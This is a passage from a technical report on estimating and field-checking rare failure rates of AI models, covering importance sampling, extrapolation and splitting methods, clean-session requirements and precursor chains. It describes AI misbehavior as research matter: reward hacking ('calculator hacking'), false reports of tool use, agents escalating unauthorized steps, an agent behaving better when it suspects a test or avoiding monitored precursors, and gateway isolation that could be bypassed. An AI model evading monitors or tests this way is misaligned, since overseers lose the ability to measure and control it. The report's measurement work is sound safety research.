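Suppose the real model misbehaves in one in a million answers and the proposal model in 20% of its answers. If the proposal model makes every failing answer 200,000 times as likely, each failure gets a weight of 1/200,000, or 0.000005. A sample of 1,000 answers from the proposal model contains about 200 failures, so the estimate is 200 × 0.000005/1,000, or 1 in a million. Its relative standard error is about 6%. Direct sampling would need about 250 million answers for the same precision.

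The estimate can be much worse if the proposal model doesn't amplify all failures equally. Suppose the true rate is 1 in a million and the misbehavior takes two forms. The first accounts for a tenth of that rate, and the proposal model produces it in 20% of answers. The second accounts for the rest, but the proposal model produces it only once in 10,000 answers, so each case has a weight of 0.009. About 90% of samples of 1,000 answers contain no case of the second form, and these give an estimate of 1 in 10 million, ten times too low. Nearly all the other samples contain one case, which alone adds 9 in a million and makes the estimate about nine times too high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a laboratory normally runs the study once. If it got the low estimate, the calculated standard error would still be only about 6% of that estimate, and the laboratory would have no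 sign that it had missed the second form.

Long answers also produce uneven weights. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a 5% difference in each token's probability grows to a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

A grader's false alarms can cause even larger errors. An ordinary answer has a weight of around 1, since both models produce it about equally often. If the grader wrongly flags one ordinary answer among 1,000, that mistake adds about 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, which is a thousand times the true rate in the example. A person should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights, which are usually few.

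### How far importance sampling has been checked

The first work on language models studied a narrower problem. Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the chance that a model's most probable next token would be a particular one, given inputs drawn from a known random distribution (described in Parulekar and Liu, 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*). Their importance sampling method searched for inputs that trigger the token, but for the rarest tokens it often found none and returned an estimate of zero.

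Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and study how the model's answers vary. They make the proposal model by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They used a tenth of their prompts to choose the strength of the steering and how closely the proposal should follow the original model, then drew 1,000 answers per prompt. The estimates mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 answers. They estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, with 500 samples enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000.

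The direct counts are a weak check on a rate of 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 answers would contain only one event on average, far too few to measure the rate. The comparison also left out every prompt with a direct count of zero. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and the study could not confirm them.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, provide a better check at low rates. They retrain the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps the retrained model close to the original so that the importance weights stay even. They tested the method on at least 300 events whose probabilities had been estimated independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the best-verified group, the method, including training, needed on average less than 1/800 of the computing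 that direct sampling needs.

After training, 128 samples of the smaller model, GPT-2 Small, gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability 95% of the time, on average over events rarer than 1 in 10 million. This measure is sensible because an average error from a few repetitions can miss the rare, very large errors that heavy weights cause. But the two models tested, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, are small by current standards, and the events were chosen because their probabilities were known.

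Other estimates are even lower but lack such a check. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports using 8 million generations to study outputs with properties estimated to occur once in 100 trillion samples. Yang and colleagues object that its reference values come from direct sampling, so its lowest estimates remain unverified. When they tried the paper's method on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found no cases.

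### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Safety training makes failures rarer by changing a model's token probabilities, and a laboratory that has the model from both before and after training can reverse the change. Pernice and Aranguri blended the token probabilities of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. They measured the compliance rate at blends where compliance was common, found that the logarithm of the rate changed roughly linearly with the blend, and extrapolated to the original model. The method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling. However, they tested only how well the estimates separated prompts that produced a harmful answer within 100,000 runs from those that didn't, and estimates can rank prompts correctly while still being wrong by a large factor.

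Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested the size of the estimates. A parameter α sets how far the model moves along the direction of the safety training. α is −1 for the safety-trained model and 0 for the model before that training. Positive values give models that fail more often than either.

1. *Amplify.* Generate answers at several positive values of α.
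2. *Locate.* Use the token probabilities of these unlabeled answers to choose an α at which failures should be common, but not so common that the line starts to bend.
3. *Estimate.* Draw about 1,000 fresh answers there and label them. The share that fails gives the rate at that α. The slope of the line is the average, over the failed answers, of how quickly each one's log-probability changes with α.

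The rate for the safety-trained model then follows from

ln(rate at −1) = ln(rate at α) − (α + 1) · slope

In one of the paper's examples, 124 of 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed at α = 4.5. The safety-trained model is 5.5 units from that point. Its estimated failure rate would be 3 in 100,000 with a slope of 1.5 and 9.5 in 100,000 with a slope of 1.3, so a modest error in the slope changes the estimate threefold.

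The researchers compared the method with direct counts on 41 targets, all involving Qwen3-8B writing insecure code, with rates down to a few in 100,000. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the count. Measuring the rarest targets directly can take hundreds of thousands of labeled answers. The method used about a quarter to a third as many labels as importance sampling with a labeled pilot, although on the short tests the extra unlabeled answers it needed offset much of that saving.

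Twelve of the targets were whole functions, which can be insecure in several ways. Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to these targets, using both the method's own sample and a sample chosen with a labeled pilot.

| Estimator, 12 function targets | Median multiplicative error | Within a factor of 3 | Largest multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE's extrapolated line | 1.39 | 10 | 8 |
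| Importance sampling on ALE's sample | 1.30 | 8 | 77 |
| Importance sampling with a labeled pilot | 1.42 | 10 | 63 |

The typical errors are similar, but the worst ones are not. For one target, direct counting found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000, but none of those failing programs appeared in the amplified sample. Importance sampling on that sample gave an estimate 77 times too low. Its 95% interval was narrow and far too low, running from 0.8% to 2% of the counted rate. For another target, one rare failure with a heavy weight made the estimate 11 times too high. These are the errors in the two-form example above, and they occurred in short computer programs.

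The extrapolated line did better in these cases because it uses only the failures it finds to estimate a slope. It also made large errors, including an estimate 8 times too low where the amplified model produced few of the real failures, and one 5 times too high where it produced nearly all of them. An auditor can't tell in advance which estimator to trust, because measuring how many of the real failures the sample contains requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace. A large disagreement between the two estimators is a warning, but agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

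### Splitting a rare event into steps

*Splitting methods* don't need a proposal model. They write a rare probability as a product of larger ones:

P(event) = P(step 1) · P(step 2 | step 1) · … · P(event | last step)

If an event requires six steps, each with a 1-in-10 chance given the one before, its probability is 1 in a million. A tester could estimate the chance of each step from 1,000 samples that had reached the previous one. With independent samples, the product of the six estimates would have a relative standard error of 23% after 6,000 samples. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million samples for the same precision.

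For a language model, the steps are stages in writing an answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers with equal weights that add up to 1. At regular intervals, they group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in the misbehavior. They copy answers in the more likely groups and drop some from crowded ones, dividing each group's total weight among its remaining answers. The estimated rate is the total weight of the finished answers that show the misbehavior.

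The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, since every token comes from the original model and no group loses weight, but its precision depends on the grouping. On one prompt for a small story-writing model, the rate of toxic stories was 1.24 in 100,000, based on about 1 million direct samples. The table shows how many direct samples one sample from each version was worth.

| How the procedure groups unfinished answers | Direct samples per sample |
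|---|---|
| Model's internal activations first, toxicity score later (best version) | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

Even the best version only halves the number of samples needed, and a poor choice is worse than ordinary sampling. The best version's estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, but their standard deviation across repetitions was 2.0 in 100,000. The reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 is also imprecise because it is based on only 13 events, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. The tests on larger models used prompts with rates of 2.5 in 1,000 and above, where direct counting is easy.

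Splitting has an advantage when the definition of misbehavior changes after the test. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a looser threshold made the event about 6.6 times as common. With the old samples reused, the splitting estimates stayed within 15% of the new reference, while the steered proposal of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low because it had concentrated on answers that met the old definition. This matters to a developer who expects to revise the grader's criteria, because the field check will use the revised version.

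### Scoring estimates that span many powers of ten

Comparing these methods requires a score that weights an error on a 1-in-a-billion event as heavily as one on a 1-in-1,000 event. Squared error doesn't, and it also ranks an estimate of zero above one that is three times too high, although the zero misses the risk completely.

An alternative is the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate q to the estimate p:

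loss = q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work. But an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so a single zero makes a method's average score useless. Wu and Hilton avoided this by using the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Their own loss adds a small constant that keeps the result finite when the estimate is zero, and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

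In Parulekar and Liu's experiments on models with one to four layers, their splitting method generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. A competing method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. A laboratory should therefore decide how much weight to give each kind of error before it compares methods.

The same choice affects Williams and colleagues' test of Deployment Simulation against GPT-5.2's unchanged rates, in which a few common categories dominated the score. The table applies the Itakura–Saito loss to three of the categories. A negative number in any column means the simulation was better.

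| Category | Difference in their score (× 100,000) | Difference in Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist content | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Fabricated facts | +100 | +0.6 |
| Calculator hacking | +57 | +15.6 |

Under the ratio-based loss, the simulation improves on extremist content by twice as much as it worsens on fabricated facts. It is still worse on the three combined because of calculator hacking.

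### What an indirect estimate adds to a field comparison

The formula for comparing two counts needs a number of laboratory events. An indirect estimate doesn't provide one, but its typical error can be used instead. If the error in the estimate's natural logarithm has standard deviation σ, the estimate carries about as much information as 1/σ² events.

For the short code expressions in the tests of Reichherzer and colleagues, the ratio of estimate to count typically varied by a factor of 1.78, so σ is 0.58 and each estimate is about as precise as a count of three events. For whole functions, the factor was 2.36 and each estimate is about as precise as a count of 1.4 events. Some of this variation comes from chance in the direct counts, so the true equivalent counts are somewhat higher. Even with unlimited field data, a comparison based on one estimate equivalent to three events would reliably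 detect only a difference of about fivefold or more. Averaging over many prompts would help if the errors were independent, but a proposal model that never produces some kind of failure will underestimate the rate of that failure on every prompt.

These methods are still a large improvement on 1,000 runs with no misbehavior, which only show that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. The designer of a field check can use an estimate of 3 in 100,000, even with a fivefold uncertainty, to work out roughly how many sessions to collect.

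### The prompts remain an assumption

All these estimates apply to a known set or distribution of prompts. Anthropic's forecasts assume test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts, and the paper acknowledges that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. Angell and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts and suggest modeling ordinary users' prompts as future work.

They had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the rewrites often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for the original wording would have been nearly useless for predicting what happens when users phrase the request in their own words.

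Reweighting to the field mix corrects only for kinds of prompts that the laboratory included. Suppose a laboratory correctly estimates a rate of 1 in a billion for its own prompts, but 1 in every 100,000 field prompts is of a kind it never tried, and those prompts elicit the misbehavior 10% of the time. They alone add 1 in a million to the field rate, a thousand times the laboratory's figure. More sampling of the laboratory's prompts wouldn't reveal them, so even a perfect estimate of a laboratory rate needs checking against field data.

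## How much field data catastrophe-relevant rates would need

A developer can't wait to count catastrophic events in the field, because the aim is to prevent even the first one. The check has to rely on the amount of use without such an event. The amount needed depends on the yearly risk that the developer or a regulator will accept.

### From a yearly risk to clean sessions

Let q be the accepted chance of at least one catastrophic event in a year, S the number of sessions in a year and p the rate per session. If sessions are independent, the yearly chance is 1 − e^(−pS). Setting this equal to q gives

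p = −ln(1 − q)/S ≈ q/S

Suppose q is 1% and the service handles a million sessions a day, or 365 million a year. The rate must then be below about 1 in 36 billion sessions. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 109 billion sessions without an event, or 298 years of use.

A service with a billion sessions a day collects data a thousand times faster, but its per-session limit is also a thousand times lower, so it needs the same 298 years. In general, collecting 3/p sessions at S sessions a year takes 3/(pS) years. Since pS is about q, this is about 3/q years regardless of traffic.

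| Accepted yearly chance | Rate needed at a million sessions a day | Rate needed at a billion sessions a day | Clean years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 530 million | 1 in 530 billion | 4.3 |
| 10% | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 3.5 trillion | 28 |
| 1% | 1 in 36 billion | 1 in 36 trillion | 298 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 365 billion | 1 in 365 trillion | 3,000 |

More traffic does shorten the time needed to verify a limit that applies to each use. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 self-driving cars would need more than 12 years to show that they match the human record on deaths per mile, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. An AI developer who promises a rate below 1 in a billion sessions can show it ten times sooner with ten times as many users. But at the same rate per session, the expected number of catastrophes per year also rises tenfold,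 so the promise protects the public less as the service grows.

Growth in use makes the yearly target even harder to meet. If use grows by a fraction g every year, all past exposure adds up to at most 1/g times the coming year's. The 95% upper bound on the expected number of events in the coming year is then at least 3g, no matter how long the system has run without an event. At 20% growth, the bound is at least 0.6 events, which would mean a 45% chance of at least one. If use doubles every year, it is at least 3 events, which would mean a 95% chance.

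### Life-critical software

Engineers who write software for aircraft ran into this limit decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in civil airliners. They point out that this requirement is not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft failing at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. But demonstrating the rate at 95% confidence would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or 900 years of flying by the same fleet.

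Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion for tests on the ground. A failure probability of 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight means about 10 billion hours between failures. A single test computer would take 1.14 million years on average to fail once, and 10,000 computers would take 114 years. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten test computers.

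They also considered whether a developer could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates reached the required level, about 3 in a quadrillion inputs, after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

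Littlewood and Strigini explain that such progress slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and fixing them leaves many faults that each cause failures very rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In their own example, testers of a command and control system had run it for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and for 70 times after 130.

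Their best-known result concerns software that has never failed. Under the flat Gamma prior (a = 1, b = 0), the chance that software with t₀ clean hours will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After n hours without a failure, the chance of another n hours without one is 50%, so a developer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

For an AI service in constant use, the formula gives a 25% risk that the fourth year won't be clean after three clean years. Reducing the next year's risk to 1% takes 99 clean years. That is about a third of the 298 years above because the formula averages over all the rates that are still possible given the record, while 298 clean years rule out every rate above the limit at 95% confidence.

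A prior can reduce the testing needed only by replacing the missing hours of evidence. If the prior is worth b failure-free hours, the formula becomes (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). To claim a median of a million hours to the next failure after testing for 1,000, the developer needs a prior worth 999,000 hours.

Regulators responded in two ways. Certification guidance for civil aircraft set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini considered this far short of the assurance needed. The UK nuclear industry's guidelines never allowed a safety analysis to assume that critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk had to get it from separate safeguards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the industrial standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical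 testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Self-driving miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive before their record could be compared with that of American drivers in 2013. Real fleets have since driven that many miles.

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
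|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5, 400 and about 500 years to cover the three mileages for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe in terms of deaths or injuries.

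Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. It publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers on similar streets. The counts in the table follow from its published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 156 | about 863 | 82% |
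| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 66 | about 371 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 50 | 94% |

All three reductions are far too large to be chance. The table has no row for fatal crashes because Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about 2.4 deaths over the same distance, with about a 9% chance of causing none, so even zero deaths would not have shown that Waymo's rate is lower.

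By June 2026 Waymo's total had reached 271.3 million miles, almost the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's table. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. It is also based on a national average, while Waymo argues that only local benchmarks are fair because crash rates differ so much between places.

Waymo could show so much about injuries because the improvement was large. Confirming that a car causes 20% fewer injuries than human drivers takes 161 million miles, but if it causes 80% fewer, about 8 million miles give an 87% chance of showing that it is better. An 80% reduction in deaths would take about 580 million miles to show. Waymo (2026) estimated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the 5.4 million miles Waymo's cars had driven in Atlanta. Waymo had none, but that would happen 30% of the time even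 if its cars were no safer than human drivers.

Outside checks are less favorable to Waymo but also show fewer crashes overall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four areas. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, though Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than human drivers'. Self-driving companies must report even trivial contact, so the researchers had to decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22% of 736 crashes from several companies met that standard. The comparisons also cover only the conditions the cars drive in, which Quartz (2026) describes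 as pre-mapped urban roads.

So fleets have shown an advantage over human drivers on outcomes that humans cause about once in 4 million miles, but not yet on deaths, which occur about once in 92 million miles. An AI service with a million sessions a day and a 1% yearly limit on the risk of catastrophe needs evidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 36 billion sessions. It also has no human benchmark to beat by a wide margin.

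### Conservative Bayesian inference

If clean exposure alone can't provide enough evidence, some has to come from prior beliefs, but a complete prior distribution is hard to defend. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from software reliability research, requires only a single statement from the assessor, such as "90% confident that the yearly rate is at most 0.1%". It then gives the least favorable result that any prior fitting the statement would produce.

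Let θ be the prior confidence that the yearly rate is at most ε, and let λ be the limit the developer wants to claim. After T clean years, the lowest possible confidence that the rate is below λ is

θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−λT))

The worst prior places all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above λ, because those are the good and bad rates that are hardest to tell apart using a clean record.

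With θ at 90%, ε at 0.1% and λ at 1%, one clean year raises the developer's confidence from 90% to 90.1%, and five clean years raise it to 90.4%. Reaching 95% takes 83 clean years. A developer who starts out only 50% confident needs 327 clean years to reach 95%, which is longer than the 298 years needed without any prior.

The same data constrain the chance of an event in the next year much more tightly. Before deployment, the worst prior allows a chance of just over 10%, because the 10% doubt could all fall on a system that is certain to fail. Very high rates contribute most to the average, and five clean years make them implausible. The worst-case chance for the sixth year therefore falls to about 0.8%, or about 5% for a developer who starts with 50% doubt.

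A decision about next year may need only that second figure, but the figure depends even more on θ than on the clean record. The method makes conservative assumptions about the shape of the prior but accepts θ as given. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software engineering has a long history of strong claims for development methods based on little evidence, and a developer's θ of 90% could be another such claim. The method also assumes that the rate is constant, that sessions are independent and that somebody would notice the event if it happened.

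### Borrowing exposure from earlier versions

A constant rate is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy for AI. Airliners fly for decades with software that changes slowly, but OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months. No single version will be in use long enough to accumulate five incident-free years, so the developer has to also count sessions from earlier versions.

Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles across software and hardware versions, because dividing them would reduce statistical power. It notes that studies of automatic braking also pool data from several manufacturers. The pooled figure shows how the service as a whole has compared with human drivers. Waymo relies on a separate approval process before releasing a new version.

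To borrow exposure, the developer must assume a limit on how much worse the new version can be. Suppose its rate is at most r times the old version's. If neither version has had an event in N_new and N_old sessions, the 95% bound on the new rate is

3 / (N_new + N_old/r)

With 30 million clean sessions on the new version and 300 million on the old, the bound is 1 in 110 million if the two versions have equal rates (r = 1). It is 1 in 60 million if the new version's rate may be twice the old rate, 1 in 30 million if it may be five times the old rate, and 1 in 10 million if the old sessions don't count.

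The discount compounds over a series of releases. If every release may multiply the rate by as much as r, sessions from k versions back count 1/rᵏ as much as current ones. When all versions serve equally long, the total discounted exposure never exceeds r/(r − 1) times the exposure of one version. With a release every two months and r = 2, even an endless event-free history counts as only four months of exposure, which gives an upper bound of 9 events a year. With r = 1.1, it counts as 22 months, and the bound is 1.6 events a year.

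Evidence on r exists only for common behaviors. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the largest change among the 20 categories was about fivefold. Multiplying an old rate cannot account for a new behavior, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior at or above 0.003% (about 1 in 33,000), the lowest rate they expected to detect. The yearly limit above is about a million times lower than that rate.

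Littlewood and Strigini were skeptical of borrowing evidence from earlier versions even for conventional software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and they point out that nothing limits how much a bad repair can raise the failure rate. They also show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successful releases, that is 5 in 6. This is optimistic for catastrophic risk, because nobody could have verified that the first four releases met their limit.

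Pan and colleagues suggest treating each retraining or policy change as a repair and fitting reliability growth models that include the model version. Such a model could estimate r from failures common enough to count. Using that r for a catastrophic failure assumes that updates affect rare failures the same way they affect common ones.

### Precursors

A catastrophe that is too rare to count usually has a *precursor*, a more frequent and less serious event that must happen first. As in the splitting methods, the catastrophe's rate is the precursor's rate multiplied by the chance of each later step given the one before.

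The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used this idea since 1979 in a program that examines real events at power plants, such as an emergency generator failing to start. Analysts use a model of the plant to calculate how likely damage to the reactor core would have been, given the safeguards that still worked. If that conditional chance is at least 1 in a million, the event counts as a precursor. Ten events in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a conditional chance of 1 in 10,000, would suggest core damage about once in a million reactor-years.

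The plant models use equipment failure rates. No comparable model gives the chance that an AI agent that has copied a password will go on to use it, so a developer has to measure that chance in staged tests. Suppose monitoring shows that agents take some unauthorized first step in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and the system never escalates in 300 staged tests that start from that step. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the chance of escalation, so the upper bound on the full sequence is 1 in 10 million per session.

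This treats the precursor rate as exact. If it is also an estimate, each of the two limits can be set at 97.5% confidence, as with a grader's sensitivity. The limit on escalation then rises to 1.22%, and the limit on the precursor rate depends on how many precursors the field data contain. The last column shows what the same sessions would establish on their own if none contained the catastrophic event.

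| Field data | Upper limit on the precursor rate | Bound from the chain | Bound from the clean sessions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 precursors in 1 million sessions | 1.8 in 100,000 | 1 in 4.4 million | 1 in 330,000 |
| 100 in 10 million | 1.2 in 100,000 | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 1,000 in 100 million | 1.1 in 100,000 | 1 in 7.7 million | 1 in 33 million |

Splitting the 5% error unevenly, with 1% for the precursor rate and 4% for the tests, improves the second row slightly, to 1 in 7.4 million.

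In the last row, the chain no longer improves the bound. Each field precursor that did not escalate counts as a trial of escalation, and there are 1,000 of these but only 300 staged tests. Staged tests improve the bound only if they outnumber the precursors already seen in the field.

A bound of 1 in 10 million is also far from the yearly target, since it still allows 36 events a year at a million sessions a day. With 3,650 precursors a year, a 1% yearly limit requires the chance of escalation per precursor to be below 1 in 363,000. Showing that takes about 1.1 million clean staged tests, a hundred thousand times fewer than 109 billion sessions. The number of tests is 3 times the precursors per year divided by the yearly limit q, so traffic no longer cancels out, and a service a thousand times larger needs a thousand times as many tests.

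Dividing the escalation into two further steps greatly reduces the number of tests needed. The product meets the target if each step has a chance below 1 in 603, and about 2,200 clean tests of a step are enough to show, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance is this low. But the tests of the last step must start from situations in which the system has already taken the step before it.

The developer can build realistic tests by replaying field transcripts from the precursor onward, but continuations of the same transcript are not independent. If 300 continuations come from only ten precursors and none escalates, the cautious approach is to count them as ten trials, which raises the upper bound on the escalation rate from 1% to 26%.

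### How errors multiply along the chain

The confidence limits cover only chance variation in the counts. Each factor can also be wrong because the test situation differs from the field. If three factors each have an independent error as large as that of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale, the variances add, so the product has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √3 = 1.39 on that scale. The 95% range extends a factor of e^(1.96 × 1.39), or about 15, in each direction. For an estimate of 1 in 10 million, that range is 1 in 150 million to 1 in 660,000.

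| Factors in the chain | Uncertainty either way, independent errors | Uncertainty either way, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 47 |
| 5 | 33 | 430 |

Extra steps make each factor easier to measure but widen the range, so a designer shouldn't add steps merely to reduce the number of tests. Correlated errors are plausible because a model that behaves better whenever it suspects a test would make every staged step look safer than it is.

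Multiplying factors also fails when the designer measures each safeguard separately and assumes they fail independently. Software engineers tried to gain reliability by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helped much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence at ultra-high reliability. Likewise, if two monitors miss the same 1% of dangerous actions, multiplying their miss rates understates the risk a hundredfold. To avoid this, the developer has to test the second monitor on cases the first one missed.

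### When a system skips the precursor

Physics forces a reactor through certain stages before its core melts. An AI system may have no such constraint. A capable agent that wants to cause harm could avoid the small violations that monitors look for and act only when it expects to succeed. Its precursor rate would be close to zero, and an auditor would read the clean record as evidence of safety. The full rate has a second term:

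P(catastrophe) = P(precursor) · P(escalation | precursor) + P(catastrophe without the precursor)

Staged tests that start from the precursor provide no evidence about the second term. The only field evidence about it is the absence of catastrophes, so bounding it would take 3/q years without one.

The attack on Hugging Face had a precursor, since the agents had sent unauthorized messages weeks earlier. But one case is weak evidence of how often a warning comes first, and incidents that had a warning are easier for investigators to reconstruct.

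The developer can choose precursors that the set-up makes hard to avoid. If every outside connection has to pass through a logged gateway, an agent can't send stolen data without leaving a log entry, whatever its intentions. This works only if no connection can bypass the gateway, and the isolation in OpenAI's July evaluation was incomplete.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a way to include such doubts in the calculation. The analyst estimates the probability that an assumption holds and conservatively counts every case in which it fails as a system failure. Suppose the chain gives a yearly risk of 0.2%, and the developer is 99% sure that no catastrophe can bypass the precursor. The conservative total is 0.99 × 0.2% + 1%, or about 1.2%, which exceeds a 1% limit. More staged tests could reduce only the 0.2%. To meet the limit, the developer has to become more than 99% sure that no catastrophe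 can bypass the precursor, which depends on how well the developer understands the system and its surroundings.

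## Designing a study that can check a laboratory estimate

A developer can make nearly every choice in a field check before anyone sees the field data. Choosing early matters because someone who already knows the outcomes can usually find a grader, time window or score that makes the forecast look accurate. For the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues posted their forecasts, tests and decision rules to a public registry. They later replaced the forecasts but kept the same categories, time window, score and tests.

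### Claim, exposure unit and tolerance

The claim should fit into one sentence, such as "From day 7 to day 21 after release, the model will falsely report using a tool in 1 of every 10,000 consumer chat sessions, and a field rate less than half or more than twice that will count as disagreement." Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence.

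To check whether the sentence leaves anything out, two people can apply it separately to the same hundred transcripts. Their rates will differ if one counts turns and the other counts sessions, or if they disagree about how to count a half-finished tool call.

The tolerance should be the ratio at which a decision would have been different, such as whether to delay the release. The developer can then work out which counts would refute the forecast. With five expected events and a tolerance of two, observing zero events can't show that the forecast was more than double the true rate, because the upper limit is still 60% of the forecast. Showing that the true rate is more than double the forecast takes 18 events. If no plausible count would change the decision, the study is too small.

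### A random sample and an enriched one

The sample should be drawn at random from all the use that the claim covers. If some use is excluded, the claim no longer covers it. The developer can often detect a faulty draw by comparing the sample with the service's overall records, such as the shares of sessions that used tools, lasted over an hour or were in Portuguese. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), a public log of errors in the figures the company publishes about Facebook and Instagram, records a bug that let a small amount of irrelevant data into its samples.

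At low rates a random sample contains few events, so the designer can add an *enriched stratum*, a part of the traffic where events are more common, and weight it back in the same way as a laboratory's test mix:

rate = Σ W · k/n

W is the stratum's share of all use, n the number of sessions read in it and k the number of events found.

Suppose the true misbehavior rate is 1 in 10,000 sessions, and 90% of the events happen in the 1% of sessions where a tool failed. Reviewers have the budget to check 200,000 sessions. They draw half at random from all sessions and half from sessions with a tool failure.

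| Stratum | Share of use, W | Sessions read, n | Events, k | W · k/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool failed | 1% | 101,000 | 909 | 9 in 100,000 |
| All other sessions | 99% | 99,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

The sum is 10 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of about 10%. A random sample would need about 920,000 sessions to be as precise. But if only half the events happened after tool failures, the same design would have a relative standard error of 22%, no better than a random sample of 200,000 sessions. If the stratum is badly chosen, events will appear outside it, and each of those counts as much in the estimate as 101 events inside.

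A classifier's score can replace the fixed stratum. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to each category of content. Items with more views and higher scores are likelier to enter the sample, and a language model labels them. The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator* then divides each label by its chance of selection. For N sessions and n draws it is

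rate = (1/n) · Σ y/(N · q)

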